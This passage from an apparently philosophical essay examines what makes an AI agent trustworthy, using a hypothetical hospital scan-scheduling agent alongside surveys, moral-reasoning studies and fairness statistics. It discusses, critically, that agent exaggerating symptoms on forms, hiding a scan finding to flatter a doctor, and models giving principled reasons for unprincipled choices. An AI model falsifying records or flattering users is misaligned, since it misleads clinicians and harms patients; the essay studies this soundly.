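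On this account, the exaggerating agent is untrustworthy because it makes false statements. But if it pushed other patients back by cancelling their bookings, and recorded every cancellation truthfully, it could meet all three requirements and still treat those patients badly. The account is about supplying knowledge, so it has to be combined with another account to assess an agent's other actions. The account doesn't apply to the thermometer or the car, because they don't pursue knowledge as a goal.

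The blind scan reader isn't competent as a general cancer detector. But Marchal and colleagues' emphasis on honesty about limits suggests that a reader with the same blind spot could be useful if it disclosed that it couldn't detect common tumours. The hospital could then use it for rare tumours and have somebody else look for the common ones.

### Which disagreements matter

None of the accounts fully meets all five demands on an account of trustworthiness.

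| Account | Decides unforeseen cases | Explains the lists | Requires no human mind | Goes beyond reliability | Guides the search for evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable competence | Partly: someone must first define the task | Partly: only items that improve performance | Yes | No | Yes: tests in varied conditions |
| Simion and Kelp | Partly: unclear for new or general-purpose systems | Yes: items that help a system meet its obligations | Yes | Partly: a good thermometer qualifies | Partly: someone must first establish the function |
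| Purves and colleagues | Partly: only qualification problems | Yes: through competence, responsiveness and evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes: public evidence of competence and responsiveness |
| Manzini and colleagues | Partly: only systems with users | Partly: gives little weight to non-users | Yes | Partly: depends on limiting it to systems that choose | Yes: design, company practices and outside oversight |
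| Marchal and colleagues | Partly: only the supply of knowledge | Partly: mainly accuracy and transparency | Yes | Yes | Yes: tests of competence and honesty, and audit trails |

Some of the disagreements are only about words. Kelp and Simion would call a good thermometer trustworthy, and Durán and Pozzi would call it reliable, but they agree about what it does and that it can't apologise. The choice of word wouldn't change how anyone builds a thermometer. The question of whether a malfunctioning machine has betrayed its user or broken an "obligation" is verbal in the same way.

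Kelp and Simion think the word "trustworthy" matters in practice, because patients may not use a diagnostic system that they don't trust. That is a reason to show people how well the systems work, but it seems to give little reason to prefer one definition of trustworthiness over another, since a patient who doubts the system will want to know how many tumours it misses.

The disagreement about what standard the agent should meet affects what people build. Suppose the agent's task is to get urgent patients scanned quickly. A vendor who equates trustworthiness with reliable competence might measure the agent's success only by waiting times, and it would look like an improvement if the agent exaggerated symptoms to shorten them. A vendor who followed Manzini and colleagues would also check whether doctors approved of the agent's methods. One who followed Purves and colleagues would check what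 happened to the other patients, even if the doctors approved.

Marchal and colleagues' account would change the design in another way, because an agent that is honest about its limits needs a way to say that it doesn't know. An agent that referred one scan in twenty to a radiologist would be slower than one that always guessed, so a vendor who measured only speed would remove this feature.

The choice of standard matters most when two urgent patients need the same scanner. An agent aligned only with its user might favour that doctor's patient, while one that responded to both patients' needs might give the slot to the other patient. The vendor can't build an agent that meets both standards in such a case, so somebody has to decide whose claims should count, and by what rules.

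## Norms, honesty and goodwill in an artificial agent

According to Paulus, Malle called in a 2022 talk for translating values into the norms of a particular community. For example, the hospital that runs a scanner could set the rules for choosing between two urgent patients who need it. In a later talk, community norms are one part of a wider account of trustworthiness.

In *Could Generative Language Models Have Moral Trustworthiness?*, Malle starts with a trustor who trusts someone to do something that will benefit the trustor but also puts them at risk. The trustor accepts the risk because they expect the trustee to keep it small, based on qualities they think the trustee has. Trust is then roughly an expectation of trustworthiness. For example, a doctor who lets the hospital agent sort her patient list risks reaching a sick patient too late. She accepts this risk because she thinks the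 agent has qualities such as accuracy and honesty with her.

Malle groups the qualities into five dimensions. Two concern performance (reliable and competent) and three are moral (ethical, transparent and benevolent). A questionnaire that Malle developed with Daniel Ullman has four words for each dimension, and *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) lists it in full. The last column gives examples for the hospital agent.

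| Dimension | Words on the questionnaire | What the doctor might expect |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | reliable, predictable, dependable, consistent | It ranks the same scan the same way on Monday and on Friday |
| Competent | competent, skilled, capable, meticulous | It spots the collapsed lung |
| Ethical | ethical, principled, moral, has integrity | It doesn't push other patients back by cheating |
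| Transparent | transparent, genuine, sincere, candid | It tells her when a scan was too blurred to read |
| Benevolent | benevolent, kind, considerate, has goodwill | It takes more care over doubtful cases when she is in theatre |

### The older list of three

Singh and Singh's argument against requirement lists relied on a model of trust within organisations by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), who argue that three qualities explain most of trustworthiness. Ability is skill in a particular domain. Benevolence is the extent to which the trustor believes that the trustee wants to do them good, apart from any wish for profit. Their example is a mentor who helps a junior colleague without being required to or rewarded for it. Integrity is the trustor's perception that the trustee sticks to principles the trustor finds acceptable.

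Someone can have ability and benevolence but little integrity. Mayer and colleagues imagine an able manager who shows little integrity toward other people but keeps giving one employee resources, even when others lose out. The employee has plenty of evidence of the manager's benevolence, but she may wonder how long before the manager betrays her too. The hospital agent that exaggerates symptoms is rather like this manager, since it helps one doctor's patients by cheating other doctors' patients.

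The two lists differ on reliability and openness. Mayer and colleagues think that unreliability damages a person's integrity, while Malle counts reliability as part of performance. Malle's choice seems better for machines, because an agent that ranks the same scan differently on two days may have a technical fault rather than a lack of principle. Mayer and colleagues also divide openness between integrity and benevolence, whereas Malle makes it a separate dimension. Treating it separately lets a hospital check whether an agent reports honestly without first deciding whether it means well.

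### Sorting words

Malle and Ullman (2023) explain in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* how they arrived at the dimensions of their measure. They first expected only two, capacity and morality, but when they asked people to place 62 words on a line between these two, four dimensions fitted the answers better. Benevolence was not among the four, although other researchers had often found it in trust between people, so Ullman ran a new study that included words for it.

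In that study, 92 people sorted 41 words and phrases into two to six unlabelled groups, then named the groups. Although fewer groups would have been less work, 74% of them made four or more. The most common names were "moral" (30 people), "competent" (29), "honest" (28), "dependable" (23) and "caring" (21). Malle and Ullman analysed which words people tended to put together and found five clusters. "Fair" fell in the ethical cluster, near "principled", but it isn't one of the 20 words on the final questionnaire.

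People seem to make fewer distinctions when they judge a particular agent. Malle and Ullman report that scores on the five dimensions tend to rise and fall together, with correlations often above 0.5, and that statistical analysis usually yields only two underlying factors. A doctor may know that kindness and candour differ, yet give the agent similar scores for both because she has a good opinion of it overall.

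An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, Ullman and Malle analysed answers from 759 people, who read about a robot at work, rated it, read that its behaviour had changed, and rated it again. In one version, an airport security robot had followed most of the airport's procedures when choosing travellers to search, then began to disregard those procedures. The ratings changed in line with the new evidence, both on the dimension it concerned and on a related one. Scores for being reliable and capable moved together, as did scores for being ethical and sincere.

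Malle nevertheless says that trust responds to evidence specific to each of the five dimensions, whether people are judging humans, robots or AI. Part of the support comes from a later study by Ullman, in which news that an agent had been kind changed its benevolence score more than its other scores. The evidence is still stronger for two broad kinds of trust than for five.

It is also unclear how well the questionnaire works outside such studies. According to an expert checklist in HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust* (2024), the paper that presents the questionnaire includes no test of its validity, and much of the detail is in Ullman's doctoral work. *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) objects that people in the validation studies read descriptions of robots, so the results may not apply to people who deal with real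 ones. For example, a doctor who has used the agent for six months has much more evidence to judge it by than a participant who has read two sentences about a robot in an airport.

### People who decline to answer

The questionnaire lets people answer "Does Not Fit" when a word seems absurd for the thing they are judging. Malle reports that about 20% of people decline to judge robots on the moral dimensions, and that people are more likely to decline when the robot is simpler or looks simpler.

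Malle cites *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?* (Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues, 2021) on the effect of a robot's looks. In its first study, 21 people read about a robot guiding them out of a burning building and then rated it on an earlier version of the moral words. On average, they marked 34.3% of the words as not applicable to robots in general. In a second study, the figure was 19.4% for the same story but only 4.0% for a story about a humanoid robot that broke a promise during a computer game and apologised. Both groups were asked about robots in general, so reading a single story apparently changed people's minds about what robots can be.

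The reasons people gave make the scores harder to interpret. One participant couldn't see how a robot could be "disingenuous", and people who reasoned this way often strongly agreed that the robot was genuine. Others gave high scores because they thought robots couldn't lie. A high sincerity score can mean that the robot seems honest or that it seems too simple to be dishonest. The second view would be a serious mistake about the hospital agent, which can write anything on a form, true or false.

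### From the rating to the property

All these results concern perceived trustworthiness, as Malle and Ullman say. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review of the psychological research, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) explain that people infer what an agent is like from a few cues, and that irrelevant cues can mislead them. The review also cites evidence that people are less likely to see an AI system as unjust when they benefit from its unfair decision. A doctor whose patients keep getting early scans because an agent exaggerates their symptoms may therefore be a poor judge of whether that agent is trustworthy.

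Everett and colleagues conclude that developers should aim to make systems trustworthy rather than trusted. They add that "moral trust", as psychologists study it, requires only that people treat an AI system as a moral agent, whether or not it is one.

On whether it makes sense to treat language models as agents that have trustworthiness, Malle says the critical point is whether people treat them that way. That can be a good research question about people, but answering it may not tell us much about the models. The sorting study has the same limit.

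Still, we may be able to learn from the five dimensions what an agent needs to deserve trust. If people who trust an agent expect it to have these qualities, it will let them down if it lacks one. The dimensions also needn't matter equally. Everett and colleagues describe a preprint covering 20 AI systems, in which performance was the better indicator of trust in Google Maps and morality was the better indicator for autonomous killer drones. The hospital agent probably needs both, because it reads scans and decides which patients wait.

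To find out whether an agent has the qualities people rate it as having, we would need to describe each quality by what the agent does rather than how it strikes people. We would also need a test for each quality that could show the ratings to be wrong. Malle begins the work of description by asking what it would take to design language models that actually have the three moral qualities.

### Norm competence

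For the ethical dimension, Malle proposes norm competence. The agent must represent norms that vary in strength and are specific to a community and a context, and update them from ongoing feedback. Malle gives little more detail, but the hospital agent can illustrate what this might involve. Suppose the hospital gives four of its norms these strengths out of ten.

| Norm | Ordinary day | After a major accident |
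|---|---|---|
| Write only what the patient's record supports | 10 | 10 |
| Ask the ward before cancelling a confirmed booking | 8 | 4 |
| Scan the more urgent patient first | 7 | 9 |
| Tell waiting patients about delays | 3 | 1 |

An urgent patient needs a scan, but the next slot is booked for someone less urgent. On an ordinary day, asking the ward (8) outranks scanning the urgent patient first (7), so the agent contacts the ward before cancelling the booking. After a major accident, scanning the urgent patient first (9) outranks asking the ward (4), so the agent cancels the booking immediately and then tells the ward. In either case, it may not exaggerate the urgent patient's symptoms, because the norm about records is the strongest in both columns.

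These norms are specific to one hospital. Another hospital with a spare scanner might let its agent cancel bookings freely, even if it cared just as much about treating patients with respect. This is presumably why Malle wants to translate values into norms. An agent can't work out from "respect patients" alone whether to contact the ward, and the right translation differs from place to place.

The norms also have to change. Suppose the agent cancels a patient's scan, and a nurse complains that the patient had been fasting since midnight. The agent could become more reluctant to cancel bookings for fasting patients, for everyone on that ward, or for everyone in the hospital. The agent can't tell from one complaint which change is right, so it should probably ask.

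The hospital also needs to decide whose feedback the agent should learn from. If a doctor thanks the agent whenever her patients jump the queue, an agent that learns equally from everyone might gradually learn to exaggerate. Some norms should not change in response to any one person's praise.

Malle proposes to build such agents around behaviour trees, which are branching plans of conditions and actions that a program works through in a set order. Because the order is explicit, a human teacher can see that "cancel the booking" comes before "ask the ward" and swap them. In a project that Malle describes as ongoing, teachers refine trees by adding actions, changing priorities and introducing new contexts.

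A tree that only ranks norms doesn't specify how many small breaches would be as bad as one large one, and it covers only the situations people have put into it. A language model might well take fasting into account although nobody mentioned it, but the hospital can't inspect it, as it can a tree, to see how much weight it gives the norm about records. Malle leaves open whether language models can have norm competence. A hospital could perhaps combine the two, using a language model to suggest actions and a tree to rule some of them out.

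The larger problem is that a community can have bad norms. If the consultants' friends have always gone to the front of the queue, a norm-competent agent will learn to put them first. Mayer and colleagues' definition of integrity offers some protection, because it requires principles that the trustor finds acceptable, but the consultants do accept this norm. An ethical agent therefore seems to need something besides norm competence, such as the responsiveness to morally salient facts that Purves and colleagues require. It would have to notice that a patient it is moving down the queue is in pain, and at least tell someone.

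### Honesty and social roles

Malle's requirements for the transparent dimension are self-monitoring, explaining and truthfulness. The questionnaire uses words such as "sincere" and "candid", which show that the dimension is mainly about honesty. In requirement lists, transparency usually refers to how much people can find out about a system, so an agent that lies on forms could still count as transparent if its vendor published every detail of it.

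An agent can also mislead people without saying anything false. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) retells a story about St Athanasius, who was rowing along a river when he met his persecutors. They asked where Athanasius was, and he answered "Not far away" and rowed on. The hospital agent would mislead people in the same way if it wrote that a patient "has had severe chest pain" and left out that the pain stopped last week.

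Nejati-Mehr and colleagues think that honesty is more than saying what one believes. They consider an act honest towards someone to the extent that it gives that person objective reasons to trust the agent to cooperate in whatever the two are doing together. Objective reasons are ones a well-informed bystander would mention, even if the person concerned doesn't see them.

In conversation, they argue, this means following the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative speech. When people exchange information, a speaker should be informative enough, say only what they believe and have evidence for, stay relevant, and be clear. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues add a rule they call Consideration. Speakers shouldn't assert something if they have reason to believe that a listener who knew their evidence wouldn't rely on it, given what is at stake. In their example, a woman who has read the weather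 report and believes it won't rain can simply say so to someone wondering about an umbrella, but not to someone planning a hike that would be dangerous in the rain.

Suppose the hospital agent is right 97 times out of 100 when it reports that a patient has no collapsed lung. That may be accurate enough for ordering the queue. But if the doctor asks because she is about to send the patient home, "no collapsed lung" is a fully honest answer only if the agent adds that about 3 in 100 such reports are wrong.

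What cooperation requires also depends on the speaker's role. A lawyer who keeps quiet in court about facts that would hurt her client isn't being dishonest as a lawyer, and a therapist may decline to tell a patient what he personally thinks. A teacher who doesn't believe in evolution can still teach it honestly, because her pupils aren't there to learn her private opinions. Similarly, if a patient contacts the hospital about his appointment, the agent can refuse to discuss his scan and refer him to the doctor. But it would be dishonest to tell him that the result hadn't arrived when it had, or to keep the result from the doctor.

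Nejati-Mehr and colleagues worry that general-purpose assistants have no settled role. People use them as friends, therapists and legal advisers, sometimes within one conversation, so it may be unclear what honesty requires of the assistant at a given moment. The hospital agent's role is easier to settle because the hospital can tell the agent and everyone else what it is. Keeping that role clear gets harder if a frightened patient starts to confide in the agent.

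If an honest act is one that gives people reasons for trust, then saying that an agent deserves trust because it is honest is circular and not very informative. The conversational rules help avoid this problem, because the hospital can check whether a form was clear, relevant and supported by the record without referring to trust.

Nejati-Mehr and colleagues also hold that only something we can appropriately treat as a person can be honest or dishonest, and they take no position on whether an AI system could ever qualify. If the hospital agent doesn't, the people who marked "sincere" and "candid" as not applicable to it were right, though the doctor would still want it to follow the rules.

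### Goodwill and flattery

Malle lists social manners, goals, perspective taking and empathy under benevolence. An agent could imitate much of this without helping the doctor. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) warn that agents can produce warmth, confidence and apparent empathy whether or not they are competent, and that flattery can strengthen agreement while reducing useful correction.

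Suppose the doctor says a scan looks clear, and the agent agrees even though it has found a small shadow. She is pleased, and the patient goes home. Everett and colleagues cite a preprint suggesting that people see flattering AI tools as more intelligent and more moral. If that is right, the agent may have raised its score on the questionnaire by agreeing with her when it should have told her about the shadow.

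An example from Nejati-Mehr and colleagues suggests that an agent can flatter someone even when its goodwill is real. Suze wants her friend Jeremy to be happy more than anything else. He asks whether a piece of music he has written is good enough to show to a producer. She wants so much to please him that, without realising it, she notices only the music's good points, and she sincerely tells him that it is great. She also knows that she tends to do this. By the rule of Consideration she isn't fully honest, because Jeremy wouldn't rely on her opinion if he knew how she had formed it.

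Suze has ample goodwill, so giving the hospital agent warm feelings towards the doctor might make its flattery worse. The example also supports Malle's decision to separate benevolence from transparency, since Suze is benevolent but not fully transparent.

Goodwill in an agent could still be more than regularly acting in the user's interest. Suppose the doctor is right about 95 of every 100 scans. An agent that always agrees with her will serve her interests in those 95 cases, and so will an agent that tells her what it has found, if it reads the scans correctly. The two agents act differently only in the other five cases. We want the second agent's conduct to depend on her interests, so that it acts differently when they conflict with her wishes, and it doesn't seem to need feelings for that.

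Such an agent would still lack part of what Baier meant by goodwill, because it might not care about the doctor. Caring matters in people partly because it makes them likely to help in unforeseen situations, even when helping is unpleasant. If the doctor's interests shaped the agent's conduct in as wide a range of situations, its lack of care would make little practical difference to her, though she might reasonably feel less grateful to it than to a kind colleague.

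Like alignment with the user, goodwill towards the user can come at other people's expense. In *Toward a Scorecard (& Roadmap) for Trustworthy AI Implementations in Organizations*, Singh and Mayer imagine a bank whose AI system favours married people in mortgage decisions. A married couple who disapprove of this could see the system as high in benevolence towards them but low in integrity. An agent's goodwill towards its user therefore has to be limited by ethical standards.

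Singh and Mayer also suggest looking for goodwill in the software and the organisation together. Someone applying for a loan usually has no personal relationship with the bank, let alone with its software, so the question is whether the two together look after the interests of people like the applicant. This is appealing because some members of the organisation can literally wish people well, but a well-meaning hospital can still buy an agent that flatters its doctors.

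### Good answers and good conduct

An agent might also say the right things about norms and patients' interests without acting on them. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes how researchers now distinguish moral performance, producing morally acceptable outputs, from moral competence, the capacity to produce them for morally appropriate reasons. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that both differ from moral agency, which includes being responsible for one's actions.

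Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tried to test for competence by dividing moral reasoning into five tasks. A model had to pick out the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, say why they mattered, reach an overall judgement and identify what else it needed to know. In the first experiment, six language models and a group of ordinary people answered questions about 12 cases from earlier research, and 590 other people then compared pairs of answers. No model did significantly worse than the humans on any task, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four of the five. Its largest advantage was in picking out relevant features, where people would prefer its answer to the human one an estimated 58% of the time.

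These cases made the task easy for the models because most irrelevant details had already been left out. For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote new cases that hid the relevant features among irrelevant details. Several models did significantly worse than humans at finding the relevant features. The hospital agent's work is more like the second experiment, since nothing in a patient's record marks her fasting as relevant. The models in the first experiment are now old, so newer ones may do better. The first experiment also measured how good the answers seemed to other people, which is again a form of perceived trustworthiness.

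Zhu and Lazar (2026) report a more optimistic result in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*. Lazar also worked on the earlier study. They went back to MoReBench, a collection of moral dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good answer should cover. On a sample of 100 cases, three leading models had covered only 68% to 72% of these points in their open-ended answers. When Zhu and Lazar instead asked the models to write the lists themselves, the models' lists captured between 83.6% and 89.0% of the philosophers' points.

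This suggests that the models know more about morality than their answers show. But four much smaller models captured between 81.2% and 86.2%, even though their open-ended answers scored below 60%. Writing the list may therefore be fairly easy, and Zhu and Lazar say that it shows knowledge, not the ability to organise that knowledge into a reasonable answer. Writing a list is also further from the agent's job, because nobody asks the agent to list moral considerations before it cancels a booking.

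Other findings make it doubtful that models apply this knowledge consistently. Zhu and Lazar cite a study in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. Looking inside the models doesn't settle the question either. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work in which researchers could read moral categories from a model's internal activity. It also describes research in which models adapted their moral justifications to who they seemed to be talking to, which looks a lot like flattery.

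*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) compared the reasons that 13 models gave with the actions they chose. It graded both by stages of moral development, where higher stages stand for more principled reasoning. Some of the models gave high-stage justifications for low-stage choices. In the hospital, such an agent might write that patients have equal worth and then give the slot to the doctor who shouted. Even this test only asked models what they would do in a dilemma, and their answers had no consequences for them. The hospital would learn more by comparing the bookings the agent makes for doctors who shout and for doctors who don't.

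## Fairness and trustworthiness

The hospital checked the agent for fairness in the same way, by comparing how it treats different people. Whether the doctor can learn anything about the agent's trustworthiness from this check depends on which measure of fairness the hospital used, because there are several and they can conflict.

### Three measures and the link between them

Suppose the agent flags some patients as urgent, and the hospital later finds out which patients really were. It compares 1,000 older patients with 1,000 younger ones. The base rate, p, is the share of a group that is urgent: 50% for the older patients and 20% for the younger ones. The hospital could use any of three measures.

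| Measure | What must be the same in each group |
|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | Selection rate = flagged patients ÷ all patients |
| Equal error rates | Miss rate = urgent patients not flagged ÷ all urgent patients, and false alarm rate = non-urgent patients flagged ÷ all non-urgent patients |
| Equal predictive value | Positive predictive value (PPV) = urgent patients flagged ÷ all flagged patients |

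The philosophical paper *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, which lists eleven such measures, explains that each has some merit. If a flag brings a benefit, equal selection rates give that benefit to the same proportion of each group. Equal error rates mean that equally ill patients tend to fare equally well regardless of group. Equal predictive value makes a flag equally good evidence of illness in every group.

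An equation links these quantities, as Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, points out:

false alarm rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − miss rate)

The derivation starts with a group of N patients, of whom the agent correctly flags N × p × (1 − miss rate). Each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV false alarms on average, so the product of the two is the number of false alarms. Dividing that by N × (1 − p), the number of non-urgent patients, gives the false alarm rate.

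Suppose the agent has a PPV of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in both groups. The false alarm rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for older patients, but 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% for younger ones.

| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 500 | 200 |
| Urgent and flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Urgent but missed | 100 | 40 |
| Not urgent but flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Selection rate | 500 ÷ 1,000 = 50% | 200 ÷ 1,000 = 20% |
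| Predictive value | 400 ÷ 500 = 80% | 160 ÷ 200 = 80% |
| False alarm rate | 100 ÷ 500 = 20% | 40 ÷ 800 = 5% |

Older patients with nothing urgent are four times as likely as younger ones to get a false alarm. Closing this gap would make flags more reliable for older patients than for younger ones. For example, if the agent made only 25 false alarms among the older patients, both false alarm rates would be 5%, but a flag would be right 94% of the time for older patients and 80% for younger ones. Equal selection rates would be worse still. If the agent flagged 350 patients in each group, it would have to miss at least 150 urgent older patients and flag at least 150 younger ones who weren't urgent, however well it read the scans.

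People can disagree about whether a tool is fair because they measure fairness differently. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica criticised COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that high-risk ratings were correct about equally often for both groups. Chouldechova shows that both claims can be true. In the data ProPublica used, 51% of Black defendants reoffended, compared with 39% of white defendants, so a tool with equal predictive value had to have unequal error rates.

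Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of “fairness”*, proves a more general result about three conditions: false positive and false negative rates are the same in each group, a flag implies the same chance of urgency in each group, as does the absence of one, and the ratio of flags to urgent patients is the same in each group. When base rates differ, only a perfect agent or one that gives everybody the same answer can meet more than one of these conditions. The hospital agent meets only the third, because the number of patients it flags in each group equals the number who are urgent. Among the patients it doesn't flag, 20% of the older ones are urgent, compared with 5% of the younger ones.

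These proofs are less of a problem when base rates are close. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) note that the proofs assume people want the measures to be exactly equal, which may not be true in many real problems. If the base rates were 22% and 20%, the false alarm rates would be 5.6% and 5%, and few hospitals would mind. With base rates of 50% and 20%, the hospital has to choose which measures to equalize. AlgorithmWatch's *'Trustworthy AI' is not an appropriate framework* argues similarly that governments can't remove all bias and should decide openly which biases to accept.

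The best choice depends partly on what happens to the people the agent flags. If each false alarm means a day of needless tests, older patients with nothing urgent lose an average of 0.2 days each, and younger ones lose 0.05. If a flag only leads to a phone call, the same gap hardly matters. Chouldechova makes this kind of calculation for prison sentences and calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

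*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* goes further and argues that none of its eleven measures is necessary for fairness, except perhaps calibration. An agent is calibrated if, in every group, 30% of the patients it gives a 30% risk turn out to be urgent, and likewise for every other level of risk. The paper argues that an algorithm that is clearly fair and the best available could fail all the other measures at once, even when the groups have equal base rates, though failing them may still be some evidence of unfairness. On this view, the gap in false alarms gives the hospital a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the agent is unfair.

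Group measures also leave out other kinds of fairness. Individual fairness means treating people alike if they are alike in the ways that matter. An interviewer who marks a candidate down for poor eye contact may be unfair to him without being unfair to any group. Procedural fairness is about how someone reaches a decision, for instance whether they apply the rules consistently and let people object. An agent that moved a patient down the list for no reason would be unfair in both ways, even if the averages for every group were equal.

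### Each without the other

An agent that ignores the scans and flags one patient in five at random would have a selection rate and false alarm rate of 20% and a miss rate of 80% in every group. Its flags would be right more often for older patients because more of them are urgent. If the base rates were equal, the agent would pass all three fairness tests, but nobody should trust it with a patient.

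This lottery is arguably unfair, because it may help one of two equally ill patients and not the other. An agent that flags nobody avoids that problem, since it treats all patients alike and follows the same rule every time, but it deserves no more trust than the lottery does. We could call it unfair only if fairness includes giving sick people the care they need. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it makes competence part of fairness, and comparing groups doesn't measure competence.

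Suppose an agent finds 95% of tumours in one group of patients and 75% in another, perhaps because it learned mostly from scans of the first group. The hospital's radiologists find 85% in both. The agent's error rates are unequal, but relying on it would help patients in the first group, because it misses 5 of every 100 tumours they have and the radiologists miss 15. It would leave patients in the second group worse off, because it misses 25 of every 100 of theirs. The agent may therefore deserve to be relied on for the first group but not for the second.

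The hospital could equalise the miss rates by making the agent worse at reading the first group's scans. That would help nobody, and the agent would no longer be worth relying on for either group. The hospital could instead use the agent for the first group and radiologists for the second. This leaves a gap of ten percentage points, and patients in the second group could fairly ask why the hospital hadn't bought something that worked for them too. But their complaint would concern how the hospital spends its money, and wouldn't give patients in the first group a reason to distrust the agent.

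Comparing groups can still help someone decide whether to trust an agent. If nine tumours in ten occur in the first group, the agent finds 93% of tumours overall. A patient in the second group who saw only that figure would trust the agent too much.

### Who is involved in each

Fairness is comparative, so judging it requires at least two people or groups. Trustworthiness requires only a trustor, a trustee and a task. If a medical agent had only ever treated one patient, she could ask whether it deserved her trust, but not whether it treated her as well as it treated other patients.

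The trustor and the people affected by an agent's decisions are often different. *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* distinguishes between users, who knowingly work with a system; subjects, who are affected by its decisions and usually can't opt out; and controllers, such as developers, buyers and regulators. In the hospital, the doctor is a user and her patients are subjects. She could have good reason to trust the agent with her own list even if it treats another doctor's patients unjustly.

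These people may not mean the same thing by "fair". *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* notes that controllers apply formal criteria, and that ordinary people's ideas of fairness don't always match the statistical ones. For example, a patient who thinks that whoever has waited longest should go first may find the agent's list unfair, whatever its error rates.

### Whether fairness is part of trustworthiness

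Many people would object to separating fairness from trustworthiness. In Malle's sorting study, "fair" fell in the same cluster as "moral", and some of the papers that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed define trustworthiness partly by fairness. So people do connect the two, but they might do so because fair people are often trustworthy in other ways.

Suppose a city uses an agent to allocate public housing. The agent reads every form correctly and never loses one, but it keeps turning away qualified families from one ethnic group. It seems unfit for anyone to trust with this job, apparently because it is unjust.

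Singh and Singh find support for this view in an American court case, *Alexander v. Riga*. The owners of an apartment building lied to a Black couple because of their race, telling them that no apartments were available. The owners had to pay punitive damages as well as compensation. Singh and Singh take the punitive damages as a sign that the owners lacked integrity, one of the three parts of trustworthiness in their model. They place fairness partly under integrity and partly under ability.

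Since the owners lied, they would have been untrustworthy even if they hadn't discriminated. But if they had openly said that they didn't rent to Black people, they would have been honest, and still nobody should have trusted them to decide who gets a home.

Someone who applies for public housing trusts the city to consider her application on the same terms as everyone else's, so an agent that discriminates fails to do what she trusts it to do. The same is true of the hospital agent when it ranks patients, because each patient's place in the queue is relative to the others'. But when the agent reads scans and finds only 75% of tumours in a patient's group, she has the same reason not to rely on it whether it finds 95% or 75% in other groups. Fairness therefore seems to be part of trustworthiness for ranking patients, but for reading scans it is only evidence about whether the agent is trustworthy.

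Simion and Kelp reach a similar position from their view that a machine's obligations come from its function. They say that an AI system should be just to the extent that justice is part of its functioning properly, which depends on the context and the type of system. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) agrees that the required degree of fairness varies, even between systems in the same social setting.

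But a system's function may not require fairness where people most need it. Suppose landlords keep buying a tenant-screening program because it quietly rejects Black applicants. That history of success gives the program no obligation to be fair, and may even oblige it to discriminate. Kelp and Simion could call the program trustworthy at an immoral task, like the gang member in their example, but that describes it only from the landlords' side. The applicants also have to rely on the program, and it doesn't deserve their trust.

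An obligation to be fair can come from a role as well as from a function. A public housing office owes equal treatment to everyone who applies, and when it hands decisions to an agent, the duty goes with them. *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* notes that people expect public bodies, unlike private companies, to have an obligation to protect individuals from harm. A private landlord also has duties, as the Riga case shows, but they come from the law and not from what the landlord wants the program to do.

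Another reply, from Purves and colleagues, is that fairness is a diagnostic criterion, meaning that it is a useful test for trustworthiness but doesn't explain what trustworthiness is. They think an AI system could conceivably be trustworthy without being fair. This may seem odd, since they also require a trustworthy system to respond to the morally salient facts, and an agent that ignored injustice would presumably fail to do that.

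The two claims are consistent if "fairness" means a statistical measure such as equal selection rates. When half the older patients and a fifth of the younger ones are urgent, an agent that responds only to how ill people are will flag a larger share of the older patients. It fails the measure because it responds to the right facts. An agent that gave patients lower priority because of their race would be unfair in a deeper sense, and on Purves and colleagues' account it would also be untrustworthy.

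Singh and Singh's model suggests that the opposing view is partly right. They would count bystanders, such as a pedestrian crossing in front of a self-driving car, as trustors. If everyone an agent affects can be a trustor, then an agent that treats someone unjustly is usually untrustworthy towards that person, even if it deserves its user's trust. Injustice is therefore relevant to trustworthiness, but not every gap between groups is a reason for distrust.

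### The missed payments

An agent can also make accurate forecasts and still be unfair to someone. In *The Empathy Gap*, D'Cruz, Kidder and Varshney (2022) discuss GH, a woman who wrote to a British newspaper's advice column. Her bank had registered a default in 2016 after she missed three payments on a student overdraft. At the time, she was in an abusive relationship and had no money of her own. After she left, she discovered the default and paid off the debt at £60 a month, but her credit score still prevented her from buying a home for herself and her son.

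Most people would excuse GH for the missed payments. A lender's forecasting system uses facts only if they improve the forecast, not because they excuse the borrower. Suppose 10% of borrowers with a past default will default again, and the rate is the same for those who first defaulted because of abuse. Taking the abuse into account wouldn't improve the forecast, so a system built only to forecast would ignore it, even though it would be just as good an excuse.

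A fact can also help predict what someone will do without excusing it. D'Cruz and colleagues imagine that people in Tottenham repay their loans more often when Spurs, the local football team, are winning. A lender could use this to predict repayments, but nobody would accept a Spurs defeat as an excuse for missing one.

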